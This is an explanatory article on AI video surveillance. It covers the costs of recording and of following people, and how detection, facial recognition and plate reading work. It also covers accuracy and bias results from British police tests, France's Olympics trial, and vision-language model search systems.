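# AI video surveillance: how it works, what it costs, and how it is restricted

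## Why watching people used to be expensive

AI video surveillance uses machine-learning software to analyse camera footage. The software detects people and vehicles, identifies some of them by face or number plate, and turns the footage into searchable records. Police forces, railways and shops use it, often on cameras they had installed just to keep a recording in case something happened.

Camera surveillance requires capturing and storing images, and analyzing them to work out who is there, what they are doing, and whether it matters. For decades machines did the recording and people did nearly all of the analysis. Recording then became very cheap, but paying people to watch did not, which limited how much surveillance any police force or government could do, whatever the law allowed.

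### Recording became cheap first

Recording became much cheaper as the price of digital storage fell. *Recording Everything* (Villasenor, 2011), a Brookings Institution paper, put a gigabyte of hard-disk space at about $85,000 in mid-1984 and about five cents in 2011, after adjusting for inflation. The paper also estimated what a government would pay to store surveillance data. Storing the locations of a million people, recorded every five minutes for a year, would cost about $50, and storing a year of one person's phone calls would cost about 17 cents. Video was far more expensive. The Chinese city of Chongqing was installing up to 500,000 cameras for 12 million people, and storing a year of footage from 500,000 cameras, at 3 megabits per second each, would have cost about $300 million.

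Villasenor expected that last figure to fall a hundredfold by 2020, to $3 million, but it did not. An eight-terabyte hard disk went from roughly $200 to roughly $400 in the year to September 2026, according to Gear Live's *A 2TB SSD Now Costs $400* (2026). The new price is five cents a gigabyte, the same as in 2011 before inflation, and the earlier price was only half that. Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, attributes the doubling to demand from AI datacenters. A datacenter is a building full of computers, with the power and cooling to run them day and night, that many customers share over a network. A city can therefore rent storage for its video, or software to analyse it, without owning the machines.

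Although the forecast failed, storage is a minor expense for a shop or a police force, because an operator can keep footage for a limited time and then record over it. At five cents a gigabyte, a camera producing 3 megabits per second fills about $1.60 of disk a day. A month of footage needs roughly $49 of disk, which can be reused the next month. Villasenor noted, though, that a government would also need tools to search and analyse what it had stored, and expected it to borrow them from the commercial world.

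### The price of following one person

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates the hourly cost of each way federal agents could follow one target continuously and in secret. In *The Cost of Surveillance*, Soltani recalls that the paper was inspired by a representative's question in Congress about how tracking a person by GPS differed from following that person down the street. The paper based its scenario on *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device.

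An FBI agent of average experience cost about $130,962 a year in salary, benefits and a supplement for long hours. Over 2,600 working hours, that is $50 an hour for one agent to follow one person on foot. But a target may recognise a lone agent after a while, or slip away by changing transport. Agents therefore form a "surveillance box", standing around the target so that one of them has a clear path whichever way the target goes. The box takes five agents and costs $250 an hour.

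Following someone with one car and two agents costs $105 an hour, of which about $5 is for running the car. Using five cars with one agent each, the car version of the box, costs $275 an hour.

Police can also use tracking devices. A beeper is a radio transmitter that agents hide on a car or in something the suspect will carry. Its signal reaches two to four miles, so two agents in one car can follow out of sight. A Stingray, which locates nearby phones by imitating a mobile-phone mast, also needs a car and two agents. A GPS device doesn't require anyone to follow the suspect. Two agents spend an hour fitting it and an hour removing it, and a company charges about $40 a month for the data, so the total is $240 whether the tracking lasts a day or four weeks. The cheapest method is to ask the phone company. Bankston and Soltani used the fees that American carriers charged the police in 2009: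 $30 a month per target at Sprint, $100 a day at T-Mobile, and at AT&T $100 to start and $25 a day after that.

| Method | Cost per hour, one day | Cost per hour, 28 days | Total, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car, two agents | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| Five cars, five agents | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
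| Beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| Stingray | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Almost all the cost differences in the table come from the number of hours agents work. The beeper cuts the team from five agents to two, which saves a little over half the cost. The GPS device cuts the work to four agent-hours in total, and over 28 days the five cars cost 770 times as much as GPS tracking. Soltani's summary gives a ratio of 28 because it covers a single day, so the whole cost of fitting the device falls on that day. Bankston and Soltani then proposed a legal test based on a tenfold fall in cost.

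The paper presents these figures as rough estimates. They treat each method in isolation, though agents often combine several. They also leave out equipment because, the paper argues, an agency spreads its cost over many cases. This omission does little harm to the comparison, since even if the police bought a $1,000 GPS device and threw it away after one use, the five cars would still cost about 150 times as much.

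The other omission is the time somebody spends reviewing the data, which matters much more for video than for GPS. An agent on the street interprets events while watching them, so the $50 already pays for some analysis, while the price of the GPS device pays only for collection. GPS data need little review because they are positions and times that a computer can draw on a map. But one camera records 720 hours of video in a month. Someone on an agent's pay would cost $36,000 to watch it all, compared with $49 for the disk. Cheaper staff, or staff who watch several screens at once, would reduce that cost, but it would still be far above the price of the disk.

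### One suspect or everyone

All of these estimates concern targeted surveillance, in which an agency picks a person and then gathers information about them. Cost forced agencies to choose their targets with some care. After the *Jones* ruling, the FBI said that it had about 3,000 GPS devices in use. Bankston and Soltani calculated that secretly following 3,000 people would take 15,000 agents, at five per target, and the FBI had 13,785. Their figure is far too low, because it would require every agent to work 24 hours a day. On the 50-hour week that their paper uses to calculate pay, following one target around the clock takes about 17 agents, so 3,000 targets would take about 50,000.

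Mass surveillance gathers information about a whole population, or about everyone in a place, and picks out individuals later, if at all. The American judge Richard Posner called it "wholesale surveillance", and compared tracking every car by GPS to hiring another ten million police officers to tail them. The security writer Bruce Schneier points out in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (Schneier on Security, 2023) that stored data let investigators look back at past events even if they had no suspect at the time. They can find out where a person was last year, or which red cars used a certain road last month.

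Ordinary camera networks recorded everyone who passed, but the analysis stayed targeted. After a crime, a detective collected footage from nearby and looked for one person. No city could afford a police stakeout on every corner, as the 2026 forum essay *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* observes, but cameras spread because many people shared the cost, including shopkeepers who could each afford one that took in the street outside.

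Watching did not spread in the same way. Stanley (2019), in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for limits on surveillance, cites a 2014 industry study that implied there were about 40 million surveillance cameras in the United States, one for every eight people. Nobody ever watches the vast majority of the video. Most of the footage shows nothing of interest, and because different owners hold it, tracing one person from camera to camera takes concentrated effort. Stanley also quotes Justice Department advisers who found that after 20 minutes of watching live video, most people's attention had fallen "well below acceptable levels".

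Watching 40 million cameras, with one person per camera in each of three eight-hour shifts, would take 120 million people a day, more than a third of the American population at the time. If each person watched ten screens, it would still take 12 million, and they would miss a good deal.

### Difficulty that works like a right

No statute set that limit, but it protected people much as a statute might have. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) uses the term "structural constraint" for a physical or technical obstacle that discourages an act by making it laborious, where a law would do so by attaching a penalty. Some structural constraints are explicit, like a fence that a landowner puts up to keep strangers out. Others are latent, meaning that nobody designed them and they follow from the technology of the day. Surden proposes that where a society relies on a latent constraint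 in place of a law, policymakers should ask whether people hold something like a right, a "structural privacy right", even though no law mentions it.

One of Surden's examples is paper court records, which were public and sometimes contained social security numbers and financial details. To find these details, a stranger had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through perhaps thousands of pages. That was too much trouble for anyone to do often or at random. Then searchable court documents appeared on public websites, which removed the obstacle. Surden calls this a "rights-shift". People lost a protection they had relied on, much as if a legislature had repealed a privacy law.

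A structural constraint like this stops an act in advance and needs nobody to enforce it. For example, a driver can break a legal speed limit and risk the fine, but cannot exceed a limit that the manufacturer has built into the car. The protection lasts only as long as the act stays difficult, however, and it can fail abruptly. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in *Jones*, writing that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

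There are reasons to be careful with the word "right". Lawmakers may have left a matter to practical obstacles on purpose, or they may never have thought about it, and Surden accepts that it is often hard to tell which. Practical obstacles also block good uses as well as bad ones. The work of searching court files would have put off an honest researcher as well as an identity thief, and a shortage of people at the screens meant that nobody was looking when a passenger collapsed on an empty platform. Surden therefore advises policymakers to restrict only the particular uses that people object to, rather than rebuild the whole obstacle in law.

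High costs also protected people unevenly, which Surden's examples do not show. The expense kept governments from following everyone, but it did much less to protect a person whom a well-funded agency had already decided to follow, because $184,800 for four weeks is a lot for a town's police and little for a national security service.

### Software as the missing watcher

In 2019, Stanley predicted that this protection would soon disappear. No company or agency would ever hire enough people to watch all the stored video, but software could do the same work and was cheap to copy. Analysing video would become as cheap as collecting it. Stanley expected surveillance to change in kind as well as degree, as cameras that had stored footage in case it was needed began to monitor people continuously, often in real time.

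Stanley drew on vendors' brochures and many computer-vision papers, and warned that both contained a good deal of hype. Software in 2019 still struggled to recognise the same pedestrian on two different cameras, which a person watching the monitors can do fairly easily. But the forecast does not depend on software matching an alert guard, because most footage had no watcher at all, and the rest was often watched by someone who had stopped paying attention. Schneier's essay makes a similar argument about conversations. AI tools miss important things and get others wrong, as people do, but an agency can run millions of copies of them.

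Vision-language models are among the software that can now do this work. They are AI models that take images and text together and answer in text. An operator can give one a camera frame and ask in ordinary words whether anyone is lying on the ground. Conventional video analytics typically look for a fixed list of things that their makers trained them to find.

Running a trained model on new data is called inference. Training a model costs its developer a lot up front, but inference costs money for every new frame, so a camera that sends frames day and night creates a continuous expense.

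Models of this sort process and produce text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. They also convert images into tokens, usually more for a more detailed image. Providers commonly charge by the token, so the price of having a model monitor a camera depends on how many frames it receives per hour and how detailed they are.

AI models run on chips called accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). They suit this work far better than ordinary processors do because they carry out many simple calculations in parallel. Some cameras contain a small accelerator and analyse their own pictures, while larger models run on big groups of accelerators in datacenters. The number of cameras a government can watch at once then depends much less on how many people it employs and much more on how many accelerators it can buy or rent.

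## How software recognises faces, number plates and events

Most video analytics software is a chain of separate programs. The first turns the camera's signal into pictures, and the next finds people and vehicles in them. Later programs follow each person or vehicle, read number plates, compare faces with those on a list, and alert an operator to particular events. Each program works on the output of the one before, so an early mistake usually carries through to the end. Systems that let an operator search video in plain language add a step to this chain or replace parts of it.

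### From video to tracks

A camera compresses its video before sending it, mainly by storing only what changes between one picture and the next. The software first decodes this stream into still pictures, or frames. Stanley calculated that one minute of video at the low resolution of 640 by 480, with 30 frames a second, contains about half a billion pixels. A weak connection can deliver too few frames per second for detection to work. *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the Comité d'évaluation's official evaluation of France's trial of video analytics around the 2024 Paris Olympics, reports that this sometimes happened over a 4G link.

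An object detector takes each frame and returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "car" and a score for how well the contents fit the label. Developers train it on many images in which people have marked the objects, and it works best on scenes that resemble those images. It works less well at a distance, in darkness and in bad weather. In France, operators set up their cameras in fine weather and had to switch some of them off when heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympic Games. Detection worked better in station and metro corridors than in the open. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site outside Paris, branches moving in the wind, animals and insects set off alerts for human intruders.

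A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame, using position, movement and appearance, and gives each person or vehicle a number. The output is a track, a path with times attached. Tracks break when somebody walks behind a pillar, and the software may then count one person as two. Two people who cross in front of each other can also swap numbers.

Once software can track people and objects, fairly simple rules can detect many events. An operator can draw a zone on the picture and set an alert for when a tracked person or object enters it, when one moves against the permitted direction, or when a bag has had nobody beside it for a minute. The zone can be hard to draw because the picture is flat. A passenger standing safely on a platform can appear to be on the railway line, since their head and torso cover that part of the image.

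### The same person on another camera

A track stops at the edge of the camera's view. To continue it on another camera, the system uses person re-identification, which matches people by clothing and build because the face is often too small or turned away. A neural network turns a cropped picture of the person into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a computer measure how alike two pictures are. The system compares this embedding with those from nearby cameras and returns the closest matches. Timing helps narrow these down, since nobody can be at two distant stations a minute apart.

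The method fails when someone puts on a coat, and it has little to distinguish people by in a crowd of commuters all wearing dark coats. In 2019, Stanley also listed cluttered backgrounds, changing light, differing camera settings, obstructions and changes of pose as obstacles. A wrong match can do more damage than a missed one, because it joins two people's movements into a single record.

### Number plates

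A licence-plate reader finds the plate in the frame, corrects for the angle and reads the characters. It outputs the text with a time, a place and usually a picture, and checks the text against a list of wanted vehicles. Plates are much easier to recognise than faces because governments design them to be read and give each vehicle a unique one. Dirt, glare, steep angles, motion blur and similar characters such as B and 8 cause errors.

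Small error rates on single characters add up over a whole plate. For example, if a plate reader got each character right 99% of the time, it would read only 93% of seven-character plates correctly. Most of the misreadings would match nothing on the wanted list and so cause no stop. But they would still go into the stored records, where a search for one car could miss it or return another.

### Faces and the watchlist

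Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of faces chosen by the police. The software finds each face and rotates and scales it to a standard position. A neural network then converts it into an embedding, as it has already done with the watchlist photographs. The system scores how similar the passer-by is to each face on the list and keeps the best match from all the frames in which that person appears. If that match's score reaches a threshold, an officer receives an alert and decides whether to approach.

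Investigators who search a database after a crime often work without a threshold. The software returns a ranked list of candidates, and a person looks through them. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the main comparison of face recognition software. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) treats this kind of search as a separate mode with its own measure of error.

A low threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more strangers who resemble them. Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured this trade-off for Corsight's software in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), using video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Police had sent 401 actors, extras and cadets through the crowds, most about ten times each, for nearly 4,000 walks past the cameras. To measure the hit rate, the laboratory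 added their faces to a watchlist of about 180,000 custody photographs. It then removed them and ran the video again, so any alert for one of the 401 had to be false.

| Threshold | False alerts in the test, 180,000 faces | Expected rate, 1,800 faces | Expected rate, 18,000 faces | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 (1.20%) | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 830 | 93.8% |
| 50 | 21 (0.52%) | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 91.7% |
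| 55 | 7 (0.17%) | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 89.3% |
| 60 | 2 (0.05%) | under 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 86.7% |
| 63 | none | under 1 in 100,000 | under 1 in 20,000 | 83.1% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 cut false alerts from 48 to two and lowered the hit rate by about seven percentage points. For most police operations that trade-off is worthwhile. The laboratory extrapolated the rates for the two shorter watchlists. It assumed that a list one-tenth as long would give one-tenth as many false alerts, because each face on a watchlist is another chance of an accidental resemblance.

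The hit rates are probably higher than they would be in real use. The walkers knew not to look down at their phones while approaching the camera, and the researchers photographed them for the watchlist on the same day, whereas a wanted person's custody photograph may be years old. Even with these advantages, the hit rate at threshold 55 ranged from 84% on one Oxford Street day to 93% at Piccadilly Circus.

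### Rare targets and false alerts

The false alert rate applies to almost everyone who walks past, while the hit rate applies only to the few people on the watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are on the list. With a hit rate of 90%, the system finds 9 of the 10. With a false alert rate of 1 in 1,000, it also flags about 100 of the other 99,990. Only 9 of the roughly 109 alerts, or about 8%, are correct. A false alert rate of 1 in 1,000 is a realistic assumption because British police guidance recommends staying below it in most operations.

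At a lower false alert rate of 1 in 6,000, there would be about 17 false alerts, and 9 of the 26 alerts would be correct, or 35%. Computer Weekly reported that rate from the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test of NeoFace, software from the Japanese company NEC, with 10,000 faces on the watchlist. But if only one of the 100,000 people is on the list, the share of correct alerts falls back to about 5%. The same software at the same setting can therefore be much less useful on a street where few people on the watchlist pass by.

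### Results from laboratories and streets

Face recognition software is very accurate on good photographs. According to Policing Insight, the 16 leading algorithms in NIST's database searches miss fewer than 1% of people when false positives are held at 0.3%. The French company IDEMIA announced through asmag in August 2026 that it had come first in NIST's search of mugshots from 12 million people.

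NIST also tests one-to-one matching, as when a border gate compares a traveller with a passport. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a product ranked 112th out of more than 350 missed 1.08% of matches when set to wrongly match one pair of strangers in a million. A street camera compares each passer-by with every face on a watchlist, so at the same error rate a list of 10,000 faces would give each passer-by roughly a 1 in 100 chance of a false alert. Police therefore need a stricter threshold than a border gate does, and they have to apply it to worse pictures.

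Early street results were poor. In 2020 London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus and got eight alerts, only one of them for a wanted person, according to The Verge Today's *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*. That is about one false alert for every 1,200 faces.

The Metropolitan Police's recent figures are far better. Between September 2024 and September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces, with 10 false alerts and 962 arrests, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers didn't stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* (2026) gives a similar count of 12 false alerts in a year. South Wales Police told Computer Weekly that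 it had had no false alerts for several years.

One false alert per 300,000 faces is about fifty times lower than the rate of 1 in 6,000 in the NeoFace test. A higher threshold or a shorter watchlist would produce such a gap, and the software may also have improved. The police choose places where they expect to find wanted people, and they made one arrest for about every 3,100 faces, compared with one listed person per 10,000 in the worked example. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported 173 arrests from more than 470,000 passers-by, or one in 2,700, during a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London.

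Results at railway stations were very different. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at some of London's busiest stations and got one alert, which was false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). By the end of the trial, they had scanned more than half a million faces, still with one false alert and no arrests, according to Carter's *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (2026). The false alert rate per face was lower than the Metropolitan Police's, but the system produced no correct alerts.

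These deployments don't show how many wanted people walked past without an alert. To measure that, the police have to put known people's faces on the list and have them walk past the cameras, as they did for the 2022 video. An officer's glance at the screen is also a weak check on the software. Policing Insight cites two standard tests in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with error rates of up to 32.5% and 34%. An officer in the street, however, can also ask for a name and look at documents.

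### Differences between demographic groups

In the Corsight test at threshold 55, the hit rate ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, but the National Physical Laboratory found that the difference was not statistically significant. The false alerts are more worrying. At threshold 50, with the full watchlist of 180,000, the software wrongly flagged Black women on 2.67% of their walks and white people on none. For a watchlist of 18,000, the rate for Black women would be about 1 in 375, well above the recommended ceiling of 1 in 1,000, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable at that setting.

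It did judge the system equitable at 55 and above, where the differences were no longer significant. That is weak reassurance, because at 55 there were only seven false alerts, from one Asian man, one Black woman and one Black man, and a statistical test could hardly detect a difference with so few. The results at lower thresholds suggest that the same pattern continues at higher ones but affects fewer people. The police's own summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, says the laboratory considered thresholds 63, 55 and 50, but reports the outcome only for the two that passed. Essex Police, which had used Corsight's software, paused its deployments over potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the data-protection regulator's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026).

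The Metropolitan Police has the same problem of small numbers. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the force's ten false alerts involved Black people, and that the force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But by a rough calculation, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about one time in twenty if half of the people passing the cameras were Black, and about once in 600 if 30% were. The software may not be the only cause, since a watchlist with many Black faces also gives Black passers-by more chances of a false match.

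Database searches after a crime have shown much larger differences. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police used to search the Police National Database and found false positive rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, as DIGIT reported. The differences arose in a limited set of circumstances. Police were using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) complained that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier. Forces ran more than half a million such searches between 2018 and 2024, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use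 biased facial recognition technology*. The Home Office expected replacement software to come into use in 2026.

### Events at the Paris Olympics

The software in the French trial looked for events and did not identify individuals. A temporary law allowed the trial until March 2025. *Médaille d'or de la surveillance pour la France* (2024), by the French human-rights league LDH, reproduces the list of eight types of event that a decree permitted. The Paris police, the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP used software from Wintics, while Cannes used software from Videtics. The table gives alerts during the Olympics for the two transport operators and during the Paralympics for the Paris police.

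| Event | Operator | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden zone | RATP | 1,546 | 324 (21%) |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police | 21 | 0 |
| Crowd too dense | RATP | 346 | 41 (12%) |
| Crowd too dense | Paris police | 401 | 42 (10%) |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police | 2 | 0 |
| Abandoned object | RATP | 193 | 151 (78%) |
| Abandoned object | SNCF | 270 | 168 (62%) |
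| Fire | Paris police | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| Weapon | Cannes only | no count | no count |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Paris police | dropped before the Games | |

The Comité d'évaluation found the software broadly satisfactory at detecting entry into forbidden zones and movement in the wrong direction. A single step the wrong way could set off an alert, and shadows, reflections and passengers getting on and off trains caused false alerts. At the Nice-Cannes marathon, the software had the permitted direction reversed, and the technicians did not correct it in time for the race.

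*Crowds.* Density alerts were mostly right, partly because operators set the threshold high, often at more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. The software undercounted people in tightly packed crowds. There were too few alerts for sudden movements to judge their accuracy. RATP set the required speed so high that it got none during the Games, and elsewhere the software flagged groups who were just walking the same way.

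*Abandoned objects.* More than half of SNCF's false alerts came from station furniture, and others came from puddles and reflections. The software sometimes mistook people sitting still, some of them homeless, for objects. Of SNCF's 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment, leaving 21 useful ones. The software also missed bags when a stranger stood beside them, because it could not tell one person from another.

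*Weapons.* At the Cannes Film Festival, the software gave false alerts for outstretched arms and a person scratching their nose, and missed some police guns worn close to the body. It did better at the later Christmas market, after the city chose lower-mounted cameras and adjusted the settings. There it detected soldiers' rifles, but pushchairs and bag straps still caused false alerts.

The committee called fire and fall detection very unsatisfactory. The software flagged headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset as fires. In Cannes, fall detection flagged the pavement. In Paris, it flagged any object about the size of a person, so the police dropped it during setup.

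Very few alerts led anyone to act. Of RATP's 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics, 14 went to its security control room. Many of the others were useless, such as those for staff in places they were allowed to be. The committee counted one intervention by the Paris police and four by SNCF across the two Games. Cannes received 37,194 alarms during its film festival and sent nobody out in response. The city sent someone to check an alarm only once, at the Christmas market, where the weapon was a blunt katana won at a fairground stall.

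The Games were a poor test of usefulness, however, because police and volunteers were almost everywhere. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where patrols could not cover a large uninhabited island. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, so even software that raises many false alerts may direct their attention better than chance. The Paris police considered 55 of their alerts during the Paralympics operationally useful.

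The operators rarely checked for events the software had missed, which would have required people to watch the same video. The committee had wanted staff to stage events, such as a dropped bag or an intrusion, to see whether an alert followed. Without such tests, the trial measured how often alerts were right, but the share of real events the software detected remained mostly unknown. A French Senate inquiry concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it, and saw several reasons to extend the trial.

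## How AI models describe and search video in plain language

The detectors in the French trial could find only eight types of event. To add a ninth, such as two people exchanging a bag, a developer would have had to collect and label examples and retrain the software. Vision-language models mostly remove the need for this. They learn from huge numbers of images and texts on a wide range of subjects, so an operator can ask them about things nobody specifically trained them on.

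Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, uses zebras to show how vision-language models differ from older systems. An older system trained on many pictures of horses still needs pictures of zebras before it can recognise them. A vision-language model might recognise a zebra without ever having seen a picture of one, because its training text describes a zebra as a horse with stripes. Google promises a similar change for its home cameras in *Your smart home is getting smarter, with help from Gemini*. The owner would be told that the dog is digging in the garden instead of "animal detected".

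Intelligence services have also taken an interest in these tools. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, quotes a Financial Times report that older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while the new ones accept almost any query. An officer can look for two men handing over a bag, or a vehicle that has driven past the same spot several times. "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects," a European official told the newspaper. Schneier quotes no error rates, and some of the examples are hard, such as finding a person who has changed clothes several times in a day, which would defeat software that follows people by their clothing.

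Stanley's example is a search for a man in a purple shirt carrying a violin case. Software can run such a search in two main ways. It can compare the words directly with the pictures, or it can write a description of the video in advance and search the description.

### Matching words with pictures

The direct method uses embeddings, the lists of numbers also used in face recognition and re-identification, but here one model produces them for both pictures and sentences. CLIP, a widely used model of this type, was trained on 400 million images paired with texts. Training moved each picture's embedding towards that of its own text, so the embedding of a sentence about a violin case ends up close to those of pictures of violin cases.

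Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSea*, describe a search system of this kind built at the chip company Qualcomm. Most of the work happens before anyone types a query:

1. A tracker finds the people in the recordings and cuts the video into short clips, each cropped to one person.
2. A model turns each clip into an embedding.
3. A database stores the embedding with the camera's number, the time and the person's position in the picture.

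When a detective types "man in a purple shirt carrying a violin case", the same model turns the phrase into an embedding, and the database returns the clips whose embeddings are closest to it. A second model that can process video then examines those few clips and answers in words, with a timestamp. The detective can also attach a photograph and ask when "this person" joined a fight.

The database ranks clips by similarity, so a search for a man in purple with a violin case returns the closest clips even if no such man passed a camera. The top results may include a man in purple with a guitar case, or a man in a blue shirt with a violin case, so somebody has to look at them. The index also covers only people. A search for a violin case left on a bench could fail because the tracker discarded the footage with nobody in it.

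General-purpose embeddings are not very good at picking out pedestrians. *Enhancing Visual Representation for Text-based Person Searching* (2024) found that CLIP did poorly at this task without further training and much better after training on pedestrian pictures with descriptions. This is probably because the pictures CLIP was originally trained on looked little like the small, cropped figures that street cameras produce.

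Park and colleagues tested their system on 1,041 multiple-choice questions about surveillance videos, and it answered 66% correctly. It was much worse at identifying when events happened. They measured this by overlap, the time that the predicted and true intervals share divided by all the time that either covers. If an event lasts from 10:00:10 to 10:00:30 and the system predicts 10:00:00 to 10:00:20, the overlap is 10 seconds out of 30, or 33%. The system's average overlap was 13.6%, about ten points higher than that of earlier search systems of this type.

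### Writing the video down

The other method turns video into text first. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2024) published a design for it that other companies can build on. Many models accept only a few frames at a time, perhaps ten, and ten frames spread over an hour would miss almost everything. The software therefore cuts the video into pieces of, say, one minute, and a vision-language model writes a description of each piece. The pieces can overlap so that an event on a boundary isn't lost. Shorter pieces give better descriptions but take more computing.

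A language model then summarises the descriptions, using only the text. It might condense 30 one-minute descriptions into a paragraph about the last half-hour. It also extracts the people, objects and events and stores the links between them in a second database, so that an operator can ask how they are related.

For the violin search, the entry might record that at 14:32 a man in a purple shirt crossed the station hall with a violin case and gave it to a woman in a grey coat. The detective's query finds this entry, and a follow-up question about the woman can find others that mention her. But the search might miss the man if the model had written "a man carrying a black case", and would certainly miss him if it had written "passengers cross the hall". What the model records depends largely on its instructions, and an operator can tell it which objects and actions to mention.

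Park and colleagues argue for embeddings because converting pictures to text throws information away. An embedding loses information too, but it may preserve some likeness to a violin case that a short description left out. The advantage of text is that people can read it, and other software can summarise it and combine it with other records. NVIDIA's *How to Combine Vision-Language Models with Vector Search for Video* (2026) recommends storing written descriptions and embeddings together.

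### Why the text can outlast the video

A written log takes up far less space than the video it describes. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) limited each description to 40 words, or about 250 bytes of text. One such description every ten seconds would take up about 2 megabytes a day. A camera recording at 3 megabits per second produces 32 gigabytes a day, about 15,000 times as much.

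At five cents a gigabyte, disk space for a year of text from one camera costs about four cents, compared with about $590 for a year of video. A year of text from all 40 million cameras in Stanley's 2019 estimate for the United States would cost about $1.6 million to store, although producing the descriptions would cost far more. Embeddings take up more space than text but are still small. One embedding of 1,000 four-byte numbers every ten seconds would come to 35 megabytes a day.

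Police already treat video and text differently. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) keeps camera footage for 30 days and then records over it unless an investigation needs it (*Closed Circuit Television Systems* policy, 2026). It stores text records from its plate readers in a database that officers can search (*Domain Awareness System* policy, 2026). S.T.O.P., a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, complained that the department's 2021 draft rules kept plate-reader data for five years without giving a reason for keeping it so long (*Comment on NYPD's Draft License Plate Readers (LPR) Impact & Use Policy*, 2021).

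The NYPD says the system that combines these records does not use video analytics. But a written log of camera footage would have the same form as the plate records, with a time, a place and some text. An agency that held both could search for cars that left the station in the ten minutes after the man with the violin case did. It could run that search years after the video was gone, when nobody could check the log's description of him against the footage.

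### Alerts in ordinary words

The same models can monitor live video. In NVIDIA's design, the operator writes a rule in ordinary language, and the software checks each new piece of video against it. NVIDIA's example is a camera in a forest that raises an alert if an animal appears or a fire breaks out. Changing the rule requires no new training because the rule is part of the input, like a question typed to a chatbot. Similarly, Benschop and colleagues used one model to describe a clip and a second to compare the description with a list of labels, so they could look for a new type of event just by adding a label.

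Describing an alert in plain language saves a lot of the work of training a detector, but that work also produces pictures for testing. A developer who trains a fire detector has to collect pictures of fires, and can use some of them to measure how often the detector fails. An operator who types "alert me if there is a fire" has no such pictures, and may first learn of the failures when headlights set off the alarm or the system misses a real fire.

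### VESSI: four models on crime footage

Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, tested how well vision-language models could pick out crimes for a police officer to review. Two of the researchers work at CY4GATE, an Italian cyber-intelligence company. The team used 950 videos, about 34 hours in total, from UCF-Crime, a public collection of real surveillance footage often used in research. The videos cover 13 types of event, mostly crimes but also explosions and road accidents.

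The software took one frame per second and asked the model a yes-or-no question about it, such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" It asked each question in three wordings, from direct to roundabout. It recorded every answer with the time and a confidence score, counted anything other than yes or no as unclear, and kept the most confident "yes" frames for a person to review. The log contains only answers to that question, so an officer with a different question would have to run the model again.

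Companies released all four models between 2023 and early 2025, and each was small enough to run on one high-end consumer graphics card. The question always matched the type of event in the video, so the models never had to identify the type of crime themselves. To check the answers, the researchers reviewed 5,909 frames from 65 of the videos by hand and found the event visible in 2,342. They also asked all 13 questions about 50 ordinary videos, where any "yes" was a false alarm.

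| Model | Crime videos with at least one "yes" | Event frames caught, hand-checked | Other frames wrongly flagged | Questions about ordinary videos that got a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 67% | 25% | 6% | 1.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74% | 41% | 18% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96% | 78% | 55% | 39% |
| InstructBLIP | 99% | 95% | 82% | 62% |

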